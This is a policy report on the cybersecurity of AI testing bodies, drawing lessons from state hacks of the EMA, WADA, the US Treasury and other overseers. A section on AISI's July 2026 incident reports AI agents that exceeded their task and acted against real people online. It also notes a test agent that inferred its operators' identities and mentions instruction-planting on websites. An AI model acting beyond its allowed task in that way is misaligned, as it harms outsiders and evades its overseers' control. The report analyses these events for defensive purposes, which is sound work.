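*Pfizer/BioNTech vaccine data modification and leak (2020)*, a case page by CCDCOE, a NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre in Estonia, describes a possible first step in the attack. It says the intruders posed as colleagues in emails to selected EMA employees, and that the emails installed software that intercepted the victims' correspondence. The page cites press reports for this, including De Volkskrant's. It is unfinished and contains at least one error: it says EMA informed Pfizer and BioNTech only after the leak. The phishing account is plausible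 but needs better support.

No government appears to have publicly attributed the attack. The Dutch analyst wrote that nobody could say with certainty who was behind it, but that discrediting authorities was a method that suited states. Jean-Michel Doan of the French security company Sekoia also thought state-affiliated hackers were probably responsible, and compared the leak with earlier ones by Russian agents. EMA declined to comment on De Volkskrant's report. Russia has repeatedly denied Western accusations of hacking, and China says it opposes all cyberattacks.

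The case against Russia therefore rests on anonymous sources and a resemblance to other operations, which makes it credible but far from proven. Also, an intelligence service that wanted sales figures would normally keep quiet about having them, but whoever posted the files wanted attention. The same service could have stolen and posted the files, or they could have passed to somebody else who posted them.

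### Other attacks on medicines regulators and health ministries

An intruder broke into the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) computer systems on 15 October 2013, during a government shutdown, and reached several databases at its centre for biological products, including a register of blood establishments. The FDA told companies several weeks later, in a statement that *Senior Legislators Call for Investigation into Hacking of FDA Databases* (Gaffney, 2013) described as quiet.

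Members of Congress and the FDA disagreed about what the intruder got. The members wrote to the head of the FDA that the system held information on drugs and medical devices. They said the intruder had accessed confidential business information, clinical trial patient data, and the names and passwords for 14,000 accounts, about 5,000 of them active, according to SC Magazine. An FDA spokesperson said the system held only account information and that companies did not use it for submissions, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA reveals security breach affecting confidential pharma documents*.

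A congressional committee later concluded that the breach "did not result in substantial harm to the agency's network and users", as quoted in Outsourcing-Pharma's *Concerns about FDA IT security persist, House committee report says* (2015). That finding fits the FDA's version better than the letter's. The committee described the intruder only as an "unauthorized user", and nobody seems to have publicly identified the person or group. The case is therefore not evidence of state hacking, and it may not have involved any drug secrets.

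The FDA breach is better evidence of how slowly a regulator can fix its defences. *Federal Audit Finds FDA Website, Internal Network Vulnerable to Hackers* (Gaffney, 2014) reported that a government audit the following year found the agency still vulnerable to hacking. The congressional committee blamed a type of web flaw that had worried security staff for a decade, and noted that the FDA was running servers its own auditors would not accredit. FDAnews' *House Committee Slams FDA Handling of Cybersecurity Breach* reported that the agency also had no permanent head of information security.

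The FDA holds the trade secrets of much of the drug industry. GAO's *Information Security* (2016), an audit for Congress of seven FDA systems, found "a significant number of security control weaknesses". The agency spent $585 million on IT in the 2015 financial year, of which about $12 million, or roughly 2%, went to security, Brennan reported in *GAO* (2016).

The European Court of Auditors' *Cybersecurity of EU institutions, bodies and agencies* (2022) found that EU bodies' preparations did not match the threats they faced. Of the 65 bodies surveyed, 27 had no IT security strategy or plan approved by senior management. The auditors cited the EMA attack as an example of a serious incident, but they assessed EU bodies as a group and did not publish a verdict on EMA's defences. They also warned that EU bodies share networks and exchange information daily, so an intruder could use a weak one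 to reach another. In de Volkskrant's account of the Chinese intrusion, the hackers similarly reached EMA through a university.

In *Never enough* (2020), the Russian security company Kaspersky documented a clearer case of state-linked hackers targeting a health ministry. It attributed two break-ins with high confidence to Lazarus, a hacking group widely linked to North Korea. On 25 September 2020, Lazarus breached a pharmaceutical company developing a COVID-19 vaccine. It used malware called Bookcode, which Kaspersky had previously seen the group deliver through deceptive emails and compromised websites. On 27 October, Lazarus compromised two servers at a health ministry body. In both cases, the malware could give the hackers almost complete control of a machine. Kaspersky named neither victim and did not say what the hackers took.

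### How well the comparison fits AI testers

EMA and AI testing bodies both receive unpublished information from competing companies before a product goes on sale, and both add their own findings to it. The companies cannot secure these bodies' computers themselves, and they may hear about a theft only when the body notices it. An intruder at EMA found two vaccine developers' documents in one place. AISI has agreements with four AI developers, so a break-in there could expose information from more companies.

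A drug company has to give the regulator its data if it wants to sell a product, and the regulator has to keep the file to justify its decision. Pfizer and BioNTech therefore could not withdraw their documents after the attack and proceed without EMA. AI developers usually deal with testers voluntarily, so they can revoke a tester's access and continue their work.

This helps the developer limit the damage but makes a breach much more dangerous for the evaluator. EMA kept its powers and went on reviewing vaccines after the attack, whereas an independent evaluator that lost a developer's secrets might also lose its access. That risk gives evaluators a strong reason to invest in security, but also a reason to say as little as possible after an attack.

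Revoking access cannot protect documents that a tester already has, so the comparison with EMA fits better the more documents a tester receives. It fits the EU's AI Office best, because the AI Act means the office does not depend entirely on goodwill to obtain them. The office is also part of the European Commission, whose IT systems have been under attack since at least 22 October 2026 by a suspected China-backed group, according to The News International's *China-linked hackers suspected in major EU Commission cyberattack* (2026).

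The vaccine files had the most commercial value during the few months when many countries and companies were racing to produce a vaccine and only a handful were close. Purchasing plans would also have been out of date within months. Some of the manufacturing data stayed sensitive for longer. In early 2021, The BMJ asked EMA, the FDA and Canada's health department what percentage of intact mRNA they considered acceptable, and all three refused to say because the information was confidential.

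Much of what an AI tester holds, such as release dates and jailbreaks, can lose its value even faster than EMA's vaccine data. But a short useful life evidently did not deter the hackers from attacking EMA, and an AI company could exploit a stolen secret more quickly than a vaccine maker could. A rival that stole the vaccine's production data would still have needed a factory, clinical trials and regulatory approval, whereas a rival AI company with enough computing power could try out a stolen training method within days. It would also be hard to prove where the method came from.

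Hackers attacked vaccine developers as well as the regulator, so the EMA case does not show that they preferred the regulator. In July 2020, Britain accused Kremlin-linked hackers of targeting vaccine research laboratories. The Wall Street Journal reported hacking attempts on Johnson & Johnson, Novavax, AstraZeneca and several South Korean laboratories, according to SecurityWeek. In November, Reuters reported that the hackers who had targeted AstraZeneca were suspected of links to North Korea, according to Security Affairs. Lazarus broke into a vaccine company a month before it broke into the health ministry body.

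EMA could have been easier to break into than Pfizer or BioNTech. Hackers got EMA's copies of the two companies' documents, and there is no public sign that they got the companies' own copies. But a company that discovers a theft may never announce it, whereas EMA disclosed its breach while the investigation was still under way. Nobody can say which target was weaker without also knowing how often hackers tried and failed to break into each one.

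American officials assumed that attackers would look beyond the vaccine developers. In an interview quoted by Cybersecurity Dive (2020), Chris Krebs, the former head of the US cybersecurity agency, said his agency had looked for "critical weak spots" throughout the vaccine supply chain. IBM had just found a phishing campaign against organisations that help keep vaccines cold during delivery, and it suspected that a state was behind it. On this view, the regulator is one of many targets a determined state would try, and the same is probably true of an AI tester.

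A leak from an AI tester would also do a different kind of harm. EMA's opinion helps decide whether a vaccine reaches the public and influences whether people agree to take it, so discrediting the agency could have led to deaths. Most AI testers have no such power, and few people consult their findings before using a chatbot. A leak would matter more to the small group of developers and officials who decide what access the tester gets.

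A similar leak could have involved the biological vulnerabilities that AISI found in GPT-5. If someone had published the emails reporting them but not the later ones about OpenAI's fixes, readers would have got the same false impression as from EMA's November emails, even if every message was authentic.

Two of the academics whom Patnaik and Hordijk interviewed thought greater openness would help. Barbara Mintzes of the University of Sydney asked why the vaccine's production problems had become public only through a leak. Brook Baker of Northeastern University called transparency by regulators "absolutely critical" to public acceptance of vaccines. A testing body could publish its general findings and its disagreements with developers, which would remove most of their value to a leaker. It would still have to protect the most damaging secrets, such as working jailbreaks and a developer's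 training methods.

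## State attacks on other laboratories and oversight bodies

Besides EMA, hackers have attacked anti-doping agencies, the international chemical weapons watchdog, several US government bodies and a research non-profit since 2016. Governments or victims blamed Russia or China for most of these attacks. In two cases, nobody appears to have officially named the intruder.

The hackers seem to have wanted to discredit the overseer, learn about its decisions early, or steal secrets belonging to the organisations it oversees. The EMA intruders may have wanted all three. Except in the anti-doping case, these purposes are inferences from what the hackers looked at or took.

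### Discrediting the overseer

In July 2016, an investigation for the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) found that the Russian state had subverted drug testing around the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi. Sports federations then excluded about 111 Russian athletes from the 2016 Summer Games in Rio de Janeiro. Within days, officers of Russia's military intelligence service, the GRU, were preparing to hack WADA and its American counterpart, according to *U.S. Charges Russian GRU Officers with International Hacking*, the Justice Department's summary of an October 2018 indictment of seven officers. The charges are allegations, but they describe the operation in unusual detail.

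The officers set up web addresses that resembled WADA's and sent staff deceptive emails. This apparently did not get them the passwords they needed, so two of them flew to Rio and attacked the Wi-Fi networks that anti-doping officials were using. They captured the login details of an International Olympic Committee official, which gave them access to one account in WADA's database of medical and anti-doping records, but not to the rest of the database. In September they broke into the Wi-Fi of a hotel in Lausanne hosting a WADA conference. From there they took over the laptop of a senior Canadian anti-doping official, and their colleagues used that official's credentials to enter the Canadian agency's network.

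The stolen records included exemptions that let athletes take an otherwise banned medicine for a health problem. The GRU posed as an activist group called "Fancy Bears' Hack Team" and published private or medical information about roughly 250 athletes from almost 30 countries, falsely presenting legitimate medicine users as cheats. It altered some of the WADA documents before publishing them, and it contacted about 186 reporters to get the story covered. Whoever leaked EMA's emails four years later also mixed genuine and manipulated material.

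Russia had a grievance against WADA, which had just exposed Russia's doping programme. Among AI testing bodies, the US Center is in the most similar position because its mandate includes checking adversaries' AI systems for backdoors. A country whose models the Center had criticised would have a reason to embarrass it, even without any interest in American developers' secrets.

In April 2018, four GRU officers travelled to The Hague on diplomatic passports to hack the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which was investigating the poisoning of a former GRU officer in Britain. They parked a rental car next to the OPCW's headquarters with Wi-Fi hacking equipment in the boot. Dutch military intelligence interrupted them, and they left the equipment behind. Data on the equipment showed that it had been used at a Canadian official's hotel in Switzerland.

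The officers had planned to go on to the Spiez laboratory in Switzerland, which was analysing the poison for the OPCW. Nobody alleges that they stole anything from either body, so their purpose is harder to judge than in the WADA case. They may have wanted material to discredit the investigation, or to learn the chemists' findings before the OPCW announced them. Either way, they were prepared to target an outside laboratory as well as the OPCW itself. If an AI institute shares findings with a contractor or a foreign partner, hackers could likewise target that organisation.

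### Learning about decisions early

The US Commerce Department imposes export controls on technology that China wants. In 2023, Chinese hackers got into the email of its head, Gina Raimondo, the only known victim of the campaign in the cabinet, according to Anchorage Daily News' *Chinese hackers breach email of Commerce Secretary and State Department officials* (2023).

The fullest account of the theft is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US panel of officials and private experts. It attributes the theft to Storm-0558, a hacking group with ties to the Chinese government. Microsoft's email service admits anybody who presents a valid token, a digital pass that Microsoft signs with a secret key. Storm-0558 had obtained a key created in 2016 that Microsoft had meant to retire in 2021. The key should have worked only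 for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's checks made it work for business and government accounts too. The hackers could therefore forge a pass to almost any mailbox, and better passwords at the Commerce Department would not have kept them out. When the Board finished its review in March 2024, Microsoft still did not know how the hackers had obtained the key.

Storm-0558 had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. Its targets there included staff preparing the Secretary of State's trip to Beijing. It also read the email of the American ambassador to China. These targets suggest that the hackers wanted to know what American officials were planning to do about China. The State Department noticed the theft first, using a log that Microsoft offered only to customers with a premium licence. The Commerce Department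 heard about it from Microsoft a week after the State Department raised the alarm.

The US Center is part of NIST, which belongs to the Commerce Department. The theft happened before the Center existed, so it could not have exposed its evaluations. A similar theft now could expose senior Commerce officials' messages to each other about unreleased models, even if the Center protected its own computers well.

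In late 2024, hackers broke into the US Treasury. Lyngaas reported in *Chinese hackers breached US government office that assesses foreign investments* that one of their targets was the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which has broad powers to block Chinese investment. The hackers also targeted the office that administers sanctions.

*Chinese Hackers Accessed Yellen's Computer in Treasury Breach* (Bleiberg and Tarabay, 2025) describes an internal Treasury report on the damage. According to the report, the hackers reached more than 400 computers, including the Treasury Secretary's, and more than 3,000 files. They saw material on the committee's investigations but did not get into the department's email or classified systems. They got in through BeyondTrust, a software supplier, which alerted the Treasury on 8 December, and they worked outside office hours to avoid notice.

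The Treasury Department's *Treasury Sanctions Company Associated with Salt Typhoon* (2025) announced sanctions on Yin Kecheng, a Shanghai-based hacker, and linked him to the break-in and to China's Ministry of State Security. The Chinese embassy again denied that China engages in hacking.

A government that knew how the committee viewed a pending deal could advise the buyer to change the terms or withdraw. The committee's files presumably also contain confidential information from the companies involved, so the same theft could have yielded both the committee's views and company secrets. American officials told Lyngaas they worried that the unclassified documents could provide useful intelligence once somebody pieced them together. The US Center's main evaluations are also unclassified.

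This motive applies more to the EU's AI Office than to METR or AISI, which make no decisions of this kind to spy on. It may also apply to the US Center if its results influence what the government lets companies release.

### Getting at the secrets of the overseen

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps other federal bodies defend their computers. It also ran the Chemical Security Assessment Tool, an online system that held chemical plants' vulnerability assessments and site security plans. These files could help somebody attack a plant, much as a tester's findings could help somebody defeat a model's safeguards.

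CISA (2024) told the affected companies in June 2024 that an intruder had access to the system from 23 to 26 January that year. The Record's *CISA confirms hackers may have accessed data from chemical facilities* reported that the intruder got in through a flaw in a product made by Ivanti, a software company. The intruder installed a program for running commands on the Ivanti device and used it several times over two days. CISA found no sign that the intruder had moved beyond that device or copied any data, according to an advisory quoted by Security Affairs. But it could not rule out a theft and notified organisations representing more than 100,000 people, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

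CISA did not name the intruder, so this may not have been a state attack. But someone was able to break into a system run by the government's own cyber defence specialists, which is a bad sign for smaller testing bodies.

State hackers exploited the same Ivanti product that month to break into MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government. They used two previously unknown flaws to get around its extra login checks and entered NERVE, a network for research and prototyping. MITRE had followed the recommendations of both the supplier and the government, which its technology chief said "were clearly not enough" (MITRE, 2024). MITRE later blamed a Chinese state adversary. Paganini (2024) identified the group as UNC5221, a name that also appears in the Treasury's report on its own break-in.

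Of these victims, MITRE most resembles an independent evaluator, because it is a non-profit whose technical staff run experiments on NERVE, a network it shares with outsiders. MITRE found no indication that the hackers had reached its main network or its partners' systems. It did not specify in its announcements what the hackers took from NERVE, so their purpose is unclear.

The closest recent parallel is a break-in at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Treasury bureau that supervises America's national banks. Murphy and Bleiberg (2025) reported in *Hackers spied on 100 U.S. bank regulators' emails for over a year* that hackers had access to about 103 staff accounts and roughly 150,000 emails. The hackers broke in in May 2023 and kept their access until the OCC removed them in February 2025. In a letter to banks, the OCC (2025) said that they had used a service account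 with administrator's powers and that Microsoft had spotted them. In an OCC (2025) news release, its acting head, Rodney Hood, said that "long-held organizational and structural deficiencies" had contributed to the breach. The government had not attributed the attack to any group or country at that point, according to CyberScoop.

The emails contained highly sensitive information about banks' finances. Banks also regularly give the OCC assessments of their own security weaknesses (Robertson, Bleiberg and colleagues, 2025, *Banks limit information sharing with regulator after major breach*). Two months after the discovery, the OCC had not told banks whether the hackers had obtained any of these assessments. S&P Global reported that many banks had learned of the breach only from the press.

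JPMorgan Chase and Bank of New York Mellon stopped sending the OCC information electronically, though its examiners could still see records at the banks. Citigroup, which was under a stricter legal order, did not limit what it shared. After a similar theft from an AI tester, developers could withhold more than the two banks did, because developers share information voluntarily and the banks could not refuse supervision altogether.

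In July 2026, the banks' regulators (the Federal Reserve, FDIC and OCC) promised in their *Statement regarding Coordinated Federal Banking Agency Approach* to tell affected banks about a material compromise within 72 hours of establishing which banks it affects. They also said they would consider reading the most sensitive files at the bank or on its systems instead of keeping copies.

SIFMA, the securities industry's trade association, goes further in *Strengthening Sensitive Data Sharing Practices Between Supervised Institutions and Financial Regulators* (2026), recommending that firms never send out their most sensitive security material, such as the results of simulated attacks. SIFMA is right that every extra copy is another thing to steal, but its members also have an interest in showing their regulators less.

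### The selection problem

These cases show that states attack overseers, sometimes with great persistence, but not how often, because the list contains only attacks that somebody discovered and made public. Nobody knows how many attempts failed or how many intruders still have access. A similar list drawn up in January 2025 would have left out the OCC, although hackers had been reading its email for well over a year.

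The list also cannot show that overseers are easier to hack than the companies they oversee. Suppose states tried to hack 1,000 of each, and succeeded against ten overseers and 100 companies. Someone who looked only for hacked overseers would find ten cases and might conclude that overseers were easier to hack, even though attacks on companies succeeded ten times as often.

Different disclosure habits make the comparison even harder. The OCC told Congress about its breach because federal law required it to, but companies have often kept quiet. In Operation Aurora, a Chinese campaign that began in 2009, hackers broke into Google and more than two dozen other companies to steal trade secrets. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, only Google confirmed that it was a victim and publicly blamed China. The Board also reports that industry investigators have linked the campaign to Storm-0558,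 the group that later read Raimondo's email, so the same hackers may have targeted both companies and government departments.

Several of the overseers were attacked alongside other organisations. The Ivanti campaign that hit MITRE compromised more than 1,700 organisations. Fortune (2025) reported that the hackers who reached the Treasury through BeyondTrust also hit law firms and non-governmental organisations. The GRU officers who attacked WADA also allegedly sent deceptive emails to staff at Westinghouse, an American nuclear company. The Ivanti and BeyondTrust attacks exploited weaknesses in commercial products, so a company using those products could have been as exposed as an overseer.

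The Commerce theft is better evidence of what the hackers wanted. With its stolen key, Storm-0558 could open nearly any mailbox on Microsoft's service, whether it belonged to a company or a government department. It picked 22 organisations and just over 500 people, including the officials who managed relations with China. It evidently valued their email highly, but because the key worked equally well on every target, the choice is not evidence of whose defences were weakest.

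Better evidence would come from cases in which the same hackers tried to steal the same secret from a company and its overseer, and succeeded only against the overseer. None of these attacks is known to fit that description. Whether AI testers are easier targets than developers therefore depends mainly on how well each is defended.

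## How well government AI institutes are protected

AISI is probably the best protected of the government institutes. It has several times the yearly budget of its American counterpart, its own security team, and help from Britain's intelligence and cyber agencies. But it relies on a larger department whose defences it does not control. In July 2026, AI agents it was testing acted against outsiders over the internet for up to three days before its staff noticed.

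| Body | Money | Security links | Parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI (UK) | About £60 million a year | National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), defence research laboratory, former intelligence staff | Science department, but due to move to the prime minister's office |
| US Center | $10–11 million in the 2026 financial year | Separate classified testing process since June 2026 | NIST, in the Commerce Department |
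| EU AI Office | Comes out of the European Commission's budget | CERT-EU, the EU bodies' shared cyber security team | European Commission |
| Australian AI Safety Institute | About A$30 million to set it up | Guidance from the national cyber agency | Industry department |

### Budgets and staff

*Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The Star, 2026), a New York Times article from May, put government funding for AISI at £360 million, or about $480 million, and said the American Center would receive about $10 million this year. The two figures cover different periods, so they can't be compared directly.

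The Star gives no period for the £360 million. Most of it seems to come from the British government's spending plans of June 2025, which gave AISI £240 million out of £2 billion for AI, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. Highways Magazine reported that the £2 billion covers the four financial years from 2026–27 to 2029–30. If AISI spends its share evenly, it has £60 million a year, or about $80 million. The other £120 million may come from earlier years.

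According to Federal Budget IQ, Congress allotted the Center "up to $10,000,000" for the single financial year 2026, which ended in September. In a June budget presentation, NIST (2026) put the Center's funding at $11 million. AISI's yearly budget is therefore seven or eight times the Center's.

The funding gap between the Center and AISI may shrink. NIST's budget request for the 2027 financial year would raise the Center's funding to $28 million, which would leave AISI with just under three times as much. The request would also cut NIST's laboratory programmes from $843.9 million to $729.2 million.

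These figures don't separate out security spending, and AISI's budget also has to cover computing and research grants. A larger budget still helps because some security costs are nearly the same whatever an organisation's size. For example, keeping one person on watch at all hours takes at least five employees, allowing for holidays. AISI can afford that, but it would be a noticeable expense for an organisation with $11 million a year, so the Center presumably leaves much of this work to NIST and the Commerce Department.

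AISI grew from just over 30 researchers in May 2024 to more than 100 technical staff by July 2026, according to the annual report of its parent, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2026). The American Center is "tiny" and has no permanent leader, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). A temporary head may be less willing than a permanent one to stop a test or pay for better defences.

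The EU's AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, by the European Commission's count, but they included lawyers, economists and policy specialists as well as technical experts. Australia's institute opened only in 2026 and will probably depend heavily for its security on its parent organisation and on advice from elsewhere in government, such as the Australian cyber agency's *Securing AI testing environments*.

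Pay makes it harder for AISI to keep people. The Star reported that staff other than senior leaders can earn up to £145,000 a year, and that many gave up multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies to join. Some described the job as a government "tour of duty", which suggests that they do not plan to stay long. When they leave, AISI has to close their accounts and recover their devices, but they still know what they learned there. AISI also has to compete for security specialists with AI companies that can pay far more.

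### Vetting, intelligence links and classified facilities

In its job advertisements, AISI has asked recruits to pass the British civil service's basic check, which covers identity, right to work, employment history and criminal record. It strongly prefers people who could also pass a counter-terrorist check, and asks for higher clearance only for some roles. The basic check would catch a crude impostor but is much less useful against a foreign intelligence service that approaches an honest researcher a year after they join.

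With stricter vetting, AISI would lose some good candidates. The higher levels of British clearance normally require several years of residence in the UK, and AISI recruits from a small international pool. AISI could reduce the problem by limiting staff without clearance to less sensitive work. The named lists it already uses for each test would make this easier.

AISI has unusually close links to people who know how state hackers work. The Star identified the institute's interim director as Adam Beaumont, formerly a top AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. GCHQ also includes the NCSC, which advises British organisations on cyber security. AISI's research agenda lists the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory and "the national security community" among its partners.

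These links help AISI defend itself, but they also make it more interesting to spies. AISI keeps much of its research private and shares it with certain government agencies and companies, so a foreign intelligence service might find evidence there of what British intelligence thinks about a model. The Star reports that AISI's researchers do not receive information about how the top models are trained, so a thief would be unlikely to find many training methods there.

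The US Center's main evaluations are unclassified, so its everyday work lacks the protection of a classified network. Such networks have no ordinary connection to the internet and are open only to people with clearance, which can make them much harder to break into. The hackers who broke into the US Treasury in 2024, for example, did not get into its classified systems.

Classified facilities are awkward for testing AI, however, because testers cannot reach the developer's servers from an isolated network. Somebody would have to install a copy of the model inside the facility, which would protect the questions and answers better but give thieves another copy of the weights to target. It would be cheaper to test most models in the usual way and move only the most sensitive questions and findings to the classified network.

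Outsiders cannot easily judge how well the American government protects the information AI developers share with it. As of September 2026, the government had not published its voluntary framework for testing advanced models, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Developers may have seen the framework's rules on protecting their information, but outside security experts could not check them.

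### What an institute inherits from its parent

A government institute usually gets its email, laptops, offices and staff vetting from its parent department. It may run its experiments on separate computers, as AISI does on its research platform, but its staff still have to email ministers, lawyers and finance officials. An intruder in the department's email system could read those messages without access to the research platform. If the department also managed the institute's logins, the intruder might be able to reset a researcher's password and use the account.

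In January 2025 the National Audit Office, which audits public spending, reported serious weaknesses in British government departments' cyber security. Independent assessors examined 58 critical departmental IT systems in 2024 and found significant gaps in their defences. Departments also used at least 228 outdated systems, and the government did not know how vulnerable those were to attack. In 2023–24, one in three government cyber security jobs was vacant or filled by a temporary worker.

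The audit covered government as a whole, so it does not show that AISI's computers were poorly protected. AISI is much newer than most of government and did not have to build its research platform on decades-old software. The staff shortage is more relevant because it affects the people who would have to notice an intruder in the department's email.

In January 2026 the government put more money into the problem with a £210 million Government Cyber Action Plan. DSIT had taken over responsibility for the cyber resilience of public services from the Cabinet Office in June 2025, which put AISI in the same department as the officials in charge of improving the government's defences. According to a later National Audit Office overview (2025), DSIT was then one of five public bodies responsible for cyber security, and UK Research and Innovation, the research funder that DSIT oversees, was still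 running two major projects to deal with its outdated IT.

DSIT's annual report does not list espionage against AISI among the department's main risks. The department added a cyber risk in 2025–26 but defined it as disruption to essential public services. It closed an older risk whose description had included unauthorised access to sensitive data. Another risk, on research security, concerns confidence in British research as a whole. DSIT may well track threats to AISI in a more detailed or secret list, but its public priorities reflect its role in running websites for millions of people. AISI tests unreleased AI models, so it has to worry more about someone secretly copying its documents than about disruption to services.

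AISI is also due to change departments. In July 2026 Ruth Anderson, a minister in Andy Burnham's new government, said it would join the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, Computer Weekly reported. The Government Digital Service will go to a different department, responsible for digital policy, culture, media and sport. The government had placed its cyber security work inside the Digital Service, according to DSIT's *Accounting Officer Systems Statement* (2026). Unless the government splits up the service, AISI and the government's cyber officials will be in separate departments after little more than a year together.

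In October, the AI Security Institute still described itself on its website as a directorate of DSIT. Moving to an office that serves the prime minister could eventually improve its security, since such an office should take spies seriously. During the move, though, staff may have to transfer accounts, documents and building passes between two organisations. An old account that nobody closes would give hackers an easy way in, and an email asking a researcher to "confirm your new login" would look normal.

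The US Center is part of NIST, which writes the security standards that federal agencies follow, so it has expert advice close at hand. That expertise didn't protect NIST's parent, the Commerce Department, in 2023, when Chinese hackers exploited a security failure at Microsoft to read the Commerce Secretary's email. The Center could limit the damage from a similar theft by keeping its most sensitive findings out of email.

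PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that officials at the Center had recently been asked to report informally to an office of the White House. Critics worried about the Center's independence, but the arrangement also creates a security risk. Informal reporting tends to mean extra emails, calls and copies of the Center's findings, which may not follow the rules it agreed with developers. The Center has also stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News, so more of what it learns exists only in private files.

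The EU's AI Office is the least separate of the four bodies, because it is part of the Commission. The European Court of Auditors criticized EU bodies' security in 2022, and since January 2024 an EU regulation has required all of them to manage their cyber risks and report significant incidents to CERT-EU. However, it is unclear whether the hackers who have been attacking the Commission since October have reached any of the AI Office's files.

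The AI Office may also have to share some of its secrets with independent experts if the Commission appoints them to evaluate a model. Appointing experts is a sensible way to get skills the office lacks, but they may work on their own computers, which neither the Commission nor the developer controls.

### The July 2026 incident at AISI

Of these institutes, only AISI has published a detailed account of a security incident in its own testing. On the morning of 28 July 2026, its security monitoring flagged data leaving a testing system through an anonymity network, which hides where internet traffic comes from. The team running the test began investigating within minutes and found that an AI agent had been acting against real people outside AISI.

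The AI Security Institute (AISI) declared a security incident, stopped all related tests and disabled internal access to its most capable models, according to its *Incident Report* (2026). Within an hour of the alert, it had ended every run and isolated the affected machines. Later that day it cut off all users from the models involved, and it briefed the National Cyber Security Centre, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

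AISI reviewed the records of all 122 test runs, using software and expert readers. In 10 runs, agents went beyond their task and acted against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It found no evidence of real-world harm, though in several cases only an alert person outside AISI prevented harm.

AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access so that they would have the same tools as a human attacker, and had switched off the developers' filters against hacking. The agents had therefore not escaped from a sealed system. AISI already restricted internet access in all its other evaluations. It had accepted the extra risk when models were weaker, and admitted that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as they improved.

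AISI also had no system designed to watch these tests as they ran. Its general security monitoring raised the alert about the activity, which had begun on 25 July. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, called for real-time oversight and warned that detecting incidents afterwards "will not be enough" (Muncaster, 2026, *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*).

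The AI Security Institute (AISI) paused its riskiest cyber tests. On 1 October, it announced that it could resume most of its evaluation work that week, after several teams had made changes with support from the National Cyber Security Centre. Staff now have to justify giving a model internet access, and AISI monitors tests as they run. It has also reconsidered how it designs tests, assuming that a capable model may try to exceed its instructions. AISI called this only the first phase of the work.

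The pause lasted about two months, which is a long time when developers may give a tester only a few days with a new model. A foreign state that broke into AISI could cause a similar interruption without stealing anything, by forcing the institute to check and rebuild its systems.

AISI published its account within about eight days of the alert, whereas METR took more than five months to disclose the theft of its key. AISI had less reason to stay silent, since the agents had already contacted outsiders and it had to notify those affected. Even so, it admitted its own mistakes in some detail, which should make developers more confident that they would hear about a theft.

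### How much this says about foreign hackers

The incident is good evidence that AISI can respond quickly once it knows something is wrong. Its staff watched outgoing traffic, understood what the alert might mean and had the authority to stop an important test. Many victims of state hackers have done worse. The OCC, an American bank regulator, had intruders in its email for well over a year before it removed them.

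The incident is weaker evidence that AISI would notice a spy. AISI took an hour to contain it after the alert, but the agents had already been active for up to three days before that. A spy could copy a folder of test results in minutes. The warning was also conspicuous, because few organisations have much ordinary traffic through an anonymity network. A careful intruder would send stolen files through a service that AISI's staff use every day, perhaps in small amounts during office hours.

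An intruder would also be harder to contain than the agents. AISI knew which machines the agents were running on and could turn them off. After a break-in, it would first have to find out which accounts and computers the intruder controlled. Shutting down one of them too early could alert the intruder, who could then hide in another.

AISI reported that the agents did not try to break out of their isolated machines or attack its other systems. The incident therefore did not test the barriers around AISI's emails, documents and credentials, which are what foreign hackers would most want.

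Some of the changes AISI made should still help against state hackers, though better-designed test questions would not. Intruders have to get data out as well as get in, so a testing machine that can reach only a few approved addresses is much less useful to them. Tighter limits also reduce the risk that somebody could control an agent by planting instructions on a website it visits. Live monitoring, which AISI built to catch misbehaving models, might also reveal a stolen account being used to run strange tests.

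None of these changes would stop a researcher from typing a password into a convincing fake sign-in page. The hackers who impersonated an Anthropic employee in early 2026 used similar deception against American policy experts. To protect itself, AISI needs logins that do not work on fake pages and limits on what any one account can open. The July incident provides no evidence about whether it has either.

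The AI Security Institute (AISI) had been looking for weaknesses before July. According to a summary of its work, in April 2026 its engineers placed an AI agent called OpenClaw inside an isolated part of its research platform to see what it could learn. Despite AISI's initial precautions, the agent worked out the names of the organisation and one of its human operators, and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research. A human intruder with the same access could presumably have learned at least as much, and could have used the operator's name to write a convincing email.

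On 7 July, three weeks before the incident, AISI published an exercise in which it used advanced models to search its platform for misconfigurations, meaning settings that accidentally leave a system exposed. This is a good use of AISI's position, since it can test its defences with the best hacking models before most attackers have them. But the exercise probably wouldn't have prevented the incident, because the open internet access was deliberate, and software that looks for mistakes may pass over a risky setting that somebody chose.

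AISI also planned to have METR review the incident independently. METR could judge the response more impartially than AISI or its parent department. But it would need to know about weaknesses in AISI's systems to do this properly, and it would then have to protect that information too.

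## How well independent evaluators are protected

An independent evaluator has no parent department, so it does not inherit a ministry's outdated computers or vacant security posts, but it has to build or buy all its own defences. METR is the best example because it has published its confidentiality rules, an auditor's report and a frank account of two attacks. As far as METR can tell, the attackers did not get any developer's secrets, but it was slow to notice that something was wrong.

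METR is small for the material it holds, with about 30 staff in August 2025. It is funded by donations and has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on pilot risk assessments. It also partners with AISI and gives technical help to the EU's AI Office. A hacker who got deep into its systems might therefore find material from several rival companies, and perhaps from governments.

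### METR's confidentiality rules

In February 2026, METR described a system of six confidentiality levels, running from public to "internally siloed". The levels apply to funding, policy work and relationships with developers as well as to models. The name of each chat channel and document starts with its level, so staff do not have to remember the rules for it. Software prevents some mistakes, such as sharing a document outside METR without first marking it for sharing.

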